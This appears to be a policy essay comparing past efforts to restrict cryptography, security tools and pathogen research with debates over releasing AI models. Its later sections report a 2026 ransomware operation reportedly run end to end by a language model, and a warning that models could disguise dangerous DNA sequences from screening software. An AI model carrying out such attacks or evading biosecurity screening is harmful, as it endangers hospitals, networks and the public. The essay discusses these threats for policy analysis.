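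The US government used its power over patents to restrict cryptography. After the University of Wisconsin applied to patent an encryption device invented by the computer scientist George Davida, the Patent Office ordered him not to explain the device to anyone except federal agents, under threat of two years in prison. The office gave no reason or end date and offered no way to appeal. The government withdrew the order in June 1978, after protests.

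### Review by consent

Inman wanted a law on cryptography research modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, but his bill was "dead on arrival", according to the NSA's own history. He settled for a review process that was entirely voluntary. From the early 1980s, researchers could send the NSA a paper when they submitted it to a journal, and the agency would suggest changes or a delay. Researchers who disagreed could go to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.

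By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two, and it reached an agreement with the authors in both cases. Davida, who sat on the group that designed the system, voted against it because he feared it would become compulsory. The NSA feared that somebody would publish a major breakthrough before it could react. Wallerstein thought the arrangement depended on unusual conditions: a few dozen researchers who mostly knew each other, fewer than 100 papers a year, and an agency that understood the subject. The review lasted about a decade, and Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied. AI research has always had far too many people and papers for such a system.

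Secrecy had already failed to contain the central idea. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, worked out the main methods of public-key cryptography between 1970 and 1974, and GCHQ kept them secret until 1997. Researchers at Stanford and MIT independently found the same methods within a few years.

### PGP and the book

Philip Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program for encrypting email. He rushed it out in 1991 because a Senate bill urged the makers of communications systems to give the government a way to read messages. That June somebody posted PGP on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, and copies soon went abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years. Arthur reported in the Independent that exporting encryption software without a licence carried up to 51 months in prison.

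Meanwhile, MIT Press printed the program's code as a book. *Author's preface to the book* (Zimmermann, 1995) explains that the government would find it politically difficult to ban the export of something anyone could find in a library, and that readers could scan the pages back into a computer. Zimmermann applied for official clearance to export the book. Foreign bookshops didn't wait for the clearance, according to *new source of PGP sourcecode* (Hortmann, 1995), a message from a mathematician in Bremen who was rebuilding the program from the printed pages. Activists carried the code of a later version to Norway in 12 volumes totaling 6,000 pages and scanned them there, according to The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned*.

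Prosecutors dropped the investigation in January 1996. They gave no reasons and warned against reading the decision as a change of policy, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996).

### Bernstein v. United States

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to show that the export rules made no sense. They covered encryption programs but not hash functions, which turn a message of any length into a short fingerprint. So he wrote Snuffle, a program of less than four pages that converts a hash function into an encryption method. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish it, and he sued in 1995.

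In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled for Bernstein by two judges to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*. The majority held that the export licensing rules were a prior restraint, the kind of advance ban on speech that the government had sought against The Progressive. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export conflicted with national security or foreign policy. An application that went to the president had no deadline, and no court could review a refusal. The government argued that code differs from a recipe because it can control a machine directly. The majority answered that programmers also write source code for other people to read, and that speech doesn't lose its protection because it has a practical use.

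According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the appeal court withdrew its opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. The government then loosened its rules, the appeal court sent the case back to the lower court, and in 2003 Bernstein lost because he no longer had standing to sue. People who cite the case as proof that code is free speech usually leave this out. However, another appeal court ruled in 2000, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment covers source code.

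Neither ruling settles much about model weights. The 1999 judges expressly left open whether machine code, which programmers don't write for each other to read, has the same protection. Weights are even harder to read than machine code. At 3,000 characters a page, the compressed version of Kimi K3.1 Pro would fill more than 900 million pages.

### The Clipper chip

In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise, which was to put the Clipper chip in telephones. The chip would encrypt calls with a strong cipher designed by the NSA, but the government would keep a copy of each chip's own key, split between two agencies. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, a retrospective by the computer scientist Matt Blaze, explains that before a call began, each chip sent a short block of data containing the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's own key. Police with a warrant could obtain both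 halves of the chip's key, decrypt the block and listen to the call.

Blaze tested the system at AT&T Bell Laboratories in 1994. The receiving chip worked only if the block looked genuine, but it checked this with only a 16-bit code, so a random block would pass about once in 65,536 attempts. At roughly 0.04 seconds per attempt, finding one that passed took about 40 minutes on average. The user could then use the NSA's cipher without giving the police access. Forty minutes is too long to wait for a phone call, but a sender could find a fake block before encrypting a file or an email.

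NIST (1994), the government's standards agency, replied that Clipper still met its basic aim, and that no other available technology gave people strong encryption while allowing lawful wiretaps. It also stressed that the scheme was voluntary. Voluntary use was probably a bigger weakness than the flaw Blaze found, which a longer check code would have fixed, because criminals could always buy phones without the chip. Few customers wanted Clipper, and the government abandoned it within a few years. Blaze's finding suggests that outsiders should test any controls built into AI chips before anyone relies on them.

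### The relaxation and what it left behind

During the 1990s American companies could easily export only weak encryption, typically with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher found such a key in eight days by trying possible values on borrowed computers. Every extra bit doubles the work, so a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as much. But in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in less than three days.

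The government loosened its export controls in steps. At the end of 1996 it moved civilian encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department and allowed 56-bit exports by companies that promised to add a means of recovering keys. It dropped that condition in 1998. From January 2000 companies could sell encryption of any strength to most foreign customers after a technical review, and people could post source code online if they told the government where. The pressure came partly from Bernstein's lawsuit and partly from foreign competition. A 1999 survey by George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, so the controls were costing American companies sales without keeping encryption from anyone.

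Websites had supported the weak settings so that foreign browsers could connect, and many never switched them off after the rules requiring them ended. In 2015, *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, by David Adrian and colleagues, described an attack called Logjam. An attacker on the same café network as a victim could alter the first messages between the victim's browser and a website, so that the two used export-grade encryption without detecting the change. After a week of preparation, the attacker could break each connection in about a minute.

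Of the encrypted websites among the million most popular domains, 8.4% accepted the weak settings. Because 82% of the vulnerable servers relied on the same published number, a week of preparation made it possible to attack about 7% of those websites. The researchers measured how many sites were exposed, not how many people lost anything, and browser makers soon blocked the attack. But the government's rules were never meant to affect Americans, and they were still putting Americans at risk fifteen years after the government gave up.

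### What officials feared

The officials had reasonable fears. Wallerstein lists three: that foreign governments would adopt codes the NSA couldn't break, that they would learn their existing codes were weak, and that published research would help them break American codes. The last worry was serious because code machines stay in use for decades. In 1982 some American equipment dated from soon after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing systems to last until 2030. A State Department official told the court in Bernstein's case that terrorists and drug smugglers would also use encryption to hide.

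Inman later said that much less foreign traffic became unreadable than he had expected, because "there was no demand" outside governments. Hellman added that people who did use strong encryption often made mistakes that let an intelligence agency read their messages. The NSA had other ways to limit the damage. In the 1970s it asked IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48 in the cipher that became the national standard. They compromised on 56, which made the key 256 times easier to guess than IBM's original.

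Criminal investigators had a similar experience at first. American courts began publishing figures on encrypted wiretaps around 2000, and first reported some that officials couldn't read in 2012, when there were four. Since phones and messaging apps began to encrypt by default, the courts have reported hundreds of encrypted wiretaps a year, and officials have failed to read most of them. The fear came true about twenty years late, and law enforcement did not collapse.

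The restrictions may have caused some of that delay. If exporting strong encryption had been easy in 1985, software makers might have built it into everything sooner. Officials could fairly call the delay a success, but it also left ordinary email and bank records unprotected. A 1982 review, described in the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), had already warned that "security through secrecy" would hold back American technology enough to harm security. Inman has since come to a similar view. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that today he would want to know how quickly researchers could get encryption to companies, citing the theft of designs for the F-35 fighter jet.

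Hellman has had second thoughts too. He still thinks he was right about the need for encryption, but he regrets that in the heat of the dispute he listened to his ego instead of asking what was right. He realised this while watching a documentary about the scientists who built the atomic bomb.

### Publishing flaws

People who look for software flaws similarly disagreed about whom to tell. Supporters of full disclosure publish a flaw at once, so that owners can protect themselves and the maker has to act. Supporters of coordinated disclosure tell the maker first and publish after a repair. In the early 1990s makers often ignored private reports, which strengthened the case for full disclosure. Most researchers now compromise by telling the maker first and setting a deadline for publication. CERT, an American centre that handles such reports, adopted a 45-day deadline in 2000, and Google's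 researchers normally allow 90 days. Anthropic's Project Glasswing applied this idea of a head start to a whole model.

In a 2010 paper, Ashish Arora and colleagues tested whether publishing a software flaw makes the company responsible repair it faster. They found that publishing made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, if a secret flaw had a 10% chance of repair each month, publishing it would raise the chance to almost 25% and cut the average wait from about ten months to about four.

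Publication also helps attackers. In 2012 Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș used records from 11 million computers to study 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them. Those early attacks lasted ten months on average and usually hit few victims. After disclosure, attacks increased by as much as 100,000-fold. Secrecy didn't protect the first victims, but publication exposed many more people who hadn't yet installed a fix. Together, the two studies support publishing after a deadline more than publishing immediately or staying silent.

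### SATAN and Metasploit

In April 1995 Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a free program that both administrators and intruders could use to check computers on a network for known weaknesses. One newspaper compared the release to handing out rocket launchers at the local library, but the predicted wave of break-ins didn't come.

The repairs that supporters of publication might have expected did not happen either, and giving defenders a tool helps only if they use it. In late 1996 Farmer used an extended version of SATAN to check about 1,700 prominent sites, including banks and newspapers, and judged that more than 60% had serious weaknesses. Hardly any of the sites' owners noticed his checks.

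Metasploit, which H. D. Moore first released in 2003, goes further than SATAN because it includes working attacks. It has become standard equipment for professional testers. Security teams use it to show a sceptical manager that a flaw matters, and criminals use it too. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) point out in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* that Metasploit made attacks available to more people, but its collection of attacks is fixed and a person still chooses the target.

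### The Wassenaar rule on intrusion software

In 2013 the roughly 40 countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, agreed to control the systems used to create, deliver and operate intrusion software. They were targeting companies that sold spyware to repressive governments. But the text also covered technology for developing such software, which a researcher may need to describe when explaining a new flaw to a colleague abroad.

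The US Commerce Department published a draft rule in May 2015 and received more than 200 comments, most of them hostile. Security companies said they would need licences to share urgent findings with their foreign staff. Hewlett-Packard pulled out of a hacking contest in Tokyo that autumn because of uncertainty over the controls. The department withdrew its draft, and the United States reopened negotiations with the other members. In 2017 they agreed on exemptions for reporting flaws and responding to attacks, and a narrower American rule took effect in 2022.

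The controls had some effect on their original target. In 2016 Italy revoked the general export licence of Hacking Team, a spyware company in Milan. The government could do this because the company had an address, employees and customers who needed its support. It would have had no such power over an anonymous person who posted the same program online.

### Five questions about encryption and hacking tools

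| | Encryption, 1977 to 2000 | Software flaws and tools |
|---|---|---|
| What did people withhold? | Strong products from foreign buyers and, briefly, some research | Details of flaws until a repair, and some spyware |
| Who decided who got it? | The NSA and the State Department, later the Commerce Department | Whoever found the flaw, usually with the software's maker |
| Did others get there anyway? | Yes, in at least 35 other countries | Sometimes, months before publication |
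| What other control existed? | Influence over standards and research money, and warrants | Repairs, monitoring and laws against hacking |
| What did withholding cost? | Lost sales, self-censorship and weak settings that lasted until 2015 | Slower repairs, and less sharing across borders |

### Where a model differs

Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it. A drug dealer can use PGP to hide his messages, but not to break into a hospital's network. Ransomware is an important exception, because gangs lock their victims' files with the public-key methods that researchers published in the 1970s. But a gang first has to get into the victim's network, and encryption doesn't help with that, whereas a model that is good at hacking might.

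Reinventing encryption was also much easier than training a frontier model is. Bernstein needed four pages and some published mathematics. Anyone abroad with similar training could do the same, so American controls soon did little except push customers to foreign suppliers. Gomes expects restrictions on AI models to have a similar effect. He may be right as long as Chinese companies keep publishing strong models, but if they stopped, a small team could not reproduce such models by scanning printed code, as one in Norway did with the encryption program PGP.

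Browsers and open-weight models also differ in how they can be repaired. When someone publishes a flaw in a web browser, the maker can fix it, and the published details lose most of their value to attackers as people update. Nobel and colleagues argue that outsiders can see an open-weight model's bad behaviour but may only be able to guess where in the hidden training data it came from.

AI agents also remove the limits that made Metasploit manageable. They can choose their own methods, take actions nobody planned and work for people with little skill. Happe and colleagues say each of these changes has precedents, but the combination is new. They cite a July 2026 ransomware operation, the first on record that a language model reportedly carried out from start to finish. They expect attackers to gain most in the short term, though cheaper testing might eventually help small defenders.

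Their proposals still allow publication, but they would not openly publish a research model that could sabotage critical infrastructure by itself. They want review boards to judge such models before release and researchers to test them only in isolated environments. They borrow this idea from biology, where laboratories handle dangerous organisms under graded levels of containment.

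## Pathogen research: the attempt to publish for some readers only

Biologists applied graded containment to gene-splicing in February 1975, at a conference centre on Asilomar State Beach in California. They had recently learned to put genes from one organism into another, and some feared that an altered bacterium would escape and make people ill. The previous July, Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues had asked scientists everywhere to put off the riskiest experiments until they could meet, and as far as anyone knows, everyone complied.

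About 140 people came to Asilomar, mostly biologists, with some doctors, lawyers and journalists. They agreed that a few experiments should wait and that the rest could resume with precautions, from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories, that matched the estimated risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this agreement into guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen. In August 2026 it proposed replacing them with a policy for all biological hazards (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026).

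Many people at the Asilomar meeting wanted to do the experiments they were judging. Neither the public nor the laboratory technicians, who might have fallen ill first, had representatives there. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists were making public policy in private. The organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda. Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can pause risky work and restart it under rules, at least when few laboratories can do the work and most depend on grants. It is much weaker evidence about keeping knowledge from an enemy, because nobody there was trying to do that.

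### The 1918 virus

In October 2005 two papers completed the genetic sequence of the influenza virus that killed perhaps 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and reported that scientists had rebuilt it. The US government had set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) the year before to advise it on biology that people could misuse. The board reviewed both papers in September 2005. HCPLive's *Advisory board recommends withholding bird flu research details* reports that it considered asking for details to be left out, but recommended publication without limits.

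The biologist Phillip Sharp wrote in *Science* that the board had judged the scientific benefits far greater than the risk of misuse. Researchers who knew why the virus was so deadly might design better vaccines and drugs and recognise a similar virus sooner.

In the New York Times, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the computer scientist Bill Joy called the decision to publish the 1918 flu virus's genetic sequence extremely foolish. They compared the sequence to the design of an atomic bomb and thought it more dangerous, because nobody needs plutonium to make a virus. That is true, but making a virus still takes skill that a sequence doesn't provide. Peter Palese, who had worked on the reconstruction of the virus, later argued that publication had been worthwhile, since scientists then found that ordinary flu vaccines and drugs gave some protection against it.

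Nobody is known to have misused the papers. But the board could judge only the risk as it stood in 2005, when long pieces of DNA were slow and expensive to order. They are now much cheaper, and the sequence is still public. The danger of a published AI model can grow in the same way if chips get cheaper or others write better software for it.

### Two papers about bird flu

H5N1 bird flu rarely passes between people, but by early 2012 it had killed more than half of the roughly 600 people with confirmed infections. In 2011 two teams with NIH funding altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier's team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin-Madison sent its paper to *Nature*.

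The government asked the board for advice that autumn. Its 22 voting members and their advisers spent five and a half weeks on the question, including more than 24 hours of conference calls, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. On 21 November the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. NSABB (2012) explained that the board wanted to warn the world that H5N1 could cause a pandemic without helping anyone to start one.

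The board had never asked for this before and could not enforce the request. The editors agreed to consider cutting the papers only if the full versions could reach the health officials and flu researchers who needed them. NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) records that the government then began looking for a secure way to give the details to people with the right credentials.

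### Why the approved readers never got their copies

Someone had to decide who needed to know the details of the research. Bird flu was spreading in poultry in countries such as Indonesia, Egypt and Vietnam, whose officials had an obvious use for a list of dangerous mutations. Indonesia had stopped sharing virus samples in 2007 because it expected foreign companies to turn them into vaccines it couldn't afford. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) did not agree on terms for sharing samples and the resulting benefits until May 2011. That agreement might not have lasted if Indonesian scientists had needed to apply to the US government for research on a virus from Indonesia.

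The law was another obstacle. American policy since 1985 had been that the government should either classify basic research or leave it unrestricted, and the board's plan did neither. Export controls, meant to keep dangerous knowledge from foreign enemies, exempted research that scientists published openly, but cutting the papers would have removed that exemption. CTV News' *U.S. board urge limits on data in Dutch bird flu study* reports that export law would then have made it impossible to share the missing data. Foreign health officials would have been unable to receive it.

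Secrecy also came late. Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and other scientists had seen drafts.

In February 2012 the WHO brought 22 people to Geneva, including both team leaders. Most were flu specialists. They recommended publishing the work in full after a delay, according to a New York Times report relayed by the blog emptywheel (2012). They thought the world might one day need a system for approved readers, but that nobody could build one in time for these papers. A meeting with more security experts might have judged the risk differently, but it would have faced the same legal problem.

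### The second votes

The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised papers. It heard new evidence about how the findings might help monitor dangerous strains, and security officials gave it a secret briefing. One of the researchers explained that the altered virus had killed ferrets only when scientists put it directly into their airways, which made it less frightening than many had assumed. The board asked about the system for approved readers and learned that the government was still looking for one.

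This time the members unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and voted 12 to six for publishing Fouchier's after further revision. NSABB later wrote that such assessments depend on "informed but subjective judgments". CTV News reports that one member said afterwards that the board would have preferred to keep the details out. The vote therefore doesn't prove that most members thought full publication harmless, because the option they had wanted in November was no longer available.

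Michael Osterholm, a board member who studies infectious diseases, complained in a letter that the board had "just kicked the can down the road to the next manuscript". CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* reports that the board again asked the government to create a controlled-access system soon. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

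The dispute shows that a promise to share knowledge with the right people is of little use until someone has worked out who those people are, who will check them and whether the law allows it. No reader ever received a restricted copy, so the dispute is not proof that approved readers leak, although people sometimes cite it as such.

A narrower attempt in 2025 went better. Microsoft researchers and their partners found that AI could redesign dangerous proteins so that some DNA-screening software missed them. They told the software's makers first, then published a paper in *Science* without the most sensitive data. A nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, now reviews requests for that data. Their task was much easier than the board's in 2012 because the people who most needed the details were a small group of software makers, most of whom could fix their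 products.

### A Dutch licence and a year's pause

The Dutch government decided that Fouchier needed an export licence to send his paper to an American journal, because European rules covered knowledge about dangerous viruses as well as the viruses themselves. One official could therefore have held up a paper that the American board and the WHO meeting both wanted published. Fouchier objected that the rules exempted basic research, but he applied and received the licence in April 2012. His employer went to court over the principle and lost in 2013. An appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding the main question, since the government had already granted the licence.

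In January 2012, 36 leading flu researchers, by NSABB's count, announced a voluntary pause on experiments that might make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals. They meant it to last 60 days, but it lasted a year while governments reviewed their safety rules. CIDRAP's *NIH panel supports stronger safeguards for H5N1 research* describes one proposal, that staff who handled the altered viruses should avoid susceptible birds for five days. Like the scientists at Asilomar, the researchers could keep to a pause because there were few of them and they knew each other.

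### Who had the better argument

The case for withholding the details depended mainly on how many people a pandemic could kill. Suppose publication added one chance in 10,000 of a pandemic that killed ten million people. The expected loss would be 1,000 lives, so publication would have to save more than that to be worthwhile. If the added chance was one in a million, the expected loss would be ten lives. These numbers are invented, and nobody in 2012 could have said which probability was closer to the truth. The board's members also argued that the main finding was enough to alert governments, so journals could give the public most of the warning without publishing the method. Waiting also left journals free to publish the details later, since they could not take them back once published.

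Supporters of publication replied that the warning was much less useful without the details. A laboratory in Cairo that knew only that H5N1 could adapt to mammals wouldn't know which changes to look for in a sick chicken. According to HCPLive, Fouchier also stressed that people without advanced skills would find the work very hard to repeat. Palese pointed out that nobody can list in advance everyone who might use a result. A system for approved readers would probably have included the well-known flu laboratories and missed a graduate student with a new idea.

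The point about Cairo was strong in principle, but its practical value was uncertain. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and others doubted that officials could predict much from individual mutations, because the same change can have different effects in different strains. The need for skill, which Fouchier had pointed to, was good protection against amateurs in 2012 but less good against a state or a trained virologist, and it weakens as the techniques become easier. On balance, the case for waiting a few months was strong, since a short delay would do little harm and publication could not be undone. The case for withholding the details indefinitely was much weaker without a way to get them to the countries that had the disease.

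### Deciding before the experiment

After 2012 the American government paid more attention to which experiments scientists should do at all. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and other germs at federal laboratories, it paused new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS. This research gives germs new abilities, such as spreading more easily. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department began reviewing such proposals before funding them. Critics complained that the reviewers saw only a handful of projects and met in private.

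A broader policy, published in May 2024, was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The order also called for a new policy within 120 days, but that policy came more than ten months late.

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for experiments that could seriously harm society, for example by making a germ resist treatment, helping it spread or recreating an extinct one. A single independent body must first review any proposal that might meet the definition, normally within 90 days. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal money for up to five years. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), the virologist Wain-Hobson concludes that the ban covers both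 the H5N1 experiments and the rebuilding of the 1918 virus, work that the government's own advisers had once cleared for publication.

Funding agencies had until 17 November to issue detailed guidance, and universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up review committees. The 2025 suspension continues until the new system is ready.

A ban on the experiment avoids the difficulty of 2012 because there are no results to hide, but nobody learns what the experiment would have shown. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) said the policy's broad categories would weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. ASM's chief strategy officer wanted the government to pay for safer laboratories and training instead. That would reduce accidents, but it wouldn't stop someone from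 misusing a published result.

The policy hardly deals with publication. Researchers must follow any funding conditions about sensitive information, and journal editors "could consider" a stricter review of worrying papers. The policy still contains no general system for approved readers, more than 14 years after the board asked for one.

### Checking orders for DNA

Most biologists who need a piece of DNA order it from a company. Governments can intervene there even when the sequence is public, somewhat as they can guard uranium although bomb physics is in textbooks. The company compares the order with known dangerous sequences. If it finds a match, it investigates the customer, their institution and the purpose of the order before deciding whether to make the DNA.

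Companies that sell synthetic DNA began screening orders voluntarily in the mid-2000s, after scientists built poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002 (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). Screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it can win customers from one that doesn't. For this reason Gammack, whose own company sells DNA, asks Congress to make screening compulsory (*It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*). A firm that already pays for screening would gain if its competitors had to pay too, but he is right that one careless supplier can undo the others' work.

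In April 2024 the US government began requiring researchers with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA or RNA only from suppliers that screen orders, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. A stronger policy replaced it on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that approved suppliers must check orders with software tested by the standards agency NIST, verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Machines that make DNA inside a laboratory must not run jobs that the software hasn't cleared. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

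The American screening rules bind only people who take federal research money. A private company can still buy from a supplier that checks nothing. Either of two bills in Congress would change this by covering the whole market. An open letter in June called for compulsory screening and record-keeping (GEN, *Open Letter*, 2026). Hopkins thinks American rules could also spread abroad, because foreign suppliers want American customers (*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, 2026).

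Biosecurity experts mostly welcomed the November policy but doubted it was enough. 王 (2026) reports the views of three in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT said the policy would make misuse harder but a determined person could still find ways round it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that it doesn't cover every route to a dangerous germ, and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospitals. Drew Endy of Stanford worried that NIST might not get the money to do the work.

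Even the supporters' targets would let some dangerous orders through. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% screened and nine in ten of those caught a dangerous order, a buyer who picked a supplier at random would fail 72% of the time. Each further attempt would give the buyer another chance to find a careless supplier, but also another chance of being reported to the FBI. They also want to keep attackers from learning which suppliers are careless, so their plan relies partly on secrecy.

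### Five questions about pathogen research

| | The bird flu papers, 2011 to 2013 | Experiments and DNA since 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| What did people withhold? | Methods and data, for about six months | Federal money for some experiments, and DNA from suspicious buyers |
| Who decided who got it? | Journal editors, on the advice of the board and the WHO meeting, and the Dutch government | Funding agencies and their reviewers, and DNA suppliers |
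| Did others get there anyway? | Two teams had similar results at once, and a Chinese team published related work in 2013 | Private and foreign laboratories can continue where their own rules allow |
| What other control existed? | Laboratory safety rules and a voluntary pause | Screening, laboratory safety rules and licences for dangerous germs |
| What did withholding cost? | A year of research and some trust abroad | Lost knowledge about outbreaks, paperwork and slower orders |

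### Where AI is similar

Like the bird flu papers, published model weights can't be recalled, and the people they might harm have no say in their release. Developers who want to share weights only with approved people would also need to answer the questions the board couldn't answer in 2012.

A closed model avoids part of that difficulty because a developer can let people use it without giving them the weights. The board could only give a reader the missing pages or withhold them. Vetted access to AI has already reached thousands of people, which the scheme for the bird flu papers never did. Export law can still block access. Foreign members of Glasswing lost access to Mythos 5 in June 2026, much as Indonesian health officials might have lost access to the bird flu data.

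The American rules on pathogens would be hard to copy for AI, because they depend on federal grants. A university that loses NIH money for five years may have to close laboratories, but Moonshot and OpenAI don't rely on research grants. The July policy also doesn't cover purely computational work, unless it involves a country, institution or person on a restricted list. A company may train a model to design viruses without breaking the policy, but a federally funded laboratory wanting to make one of the dangerous designs would need a review or face the ban.

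DNA screening can protect people from misuse of a model that anyone can download, because it works the same way whether the customer got the design from a textbook, Claude or Kimi K3.1 Pro. AI may make screening less reliable, since most screening compares orders with known threats and, as Gammack warns, a model might disguise a dangerous sequence. Better screening software can partly solve this problem. But someone who uses a model to break into a hospital's computers doesn't have to order anything, so no supplier can refuse them.
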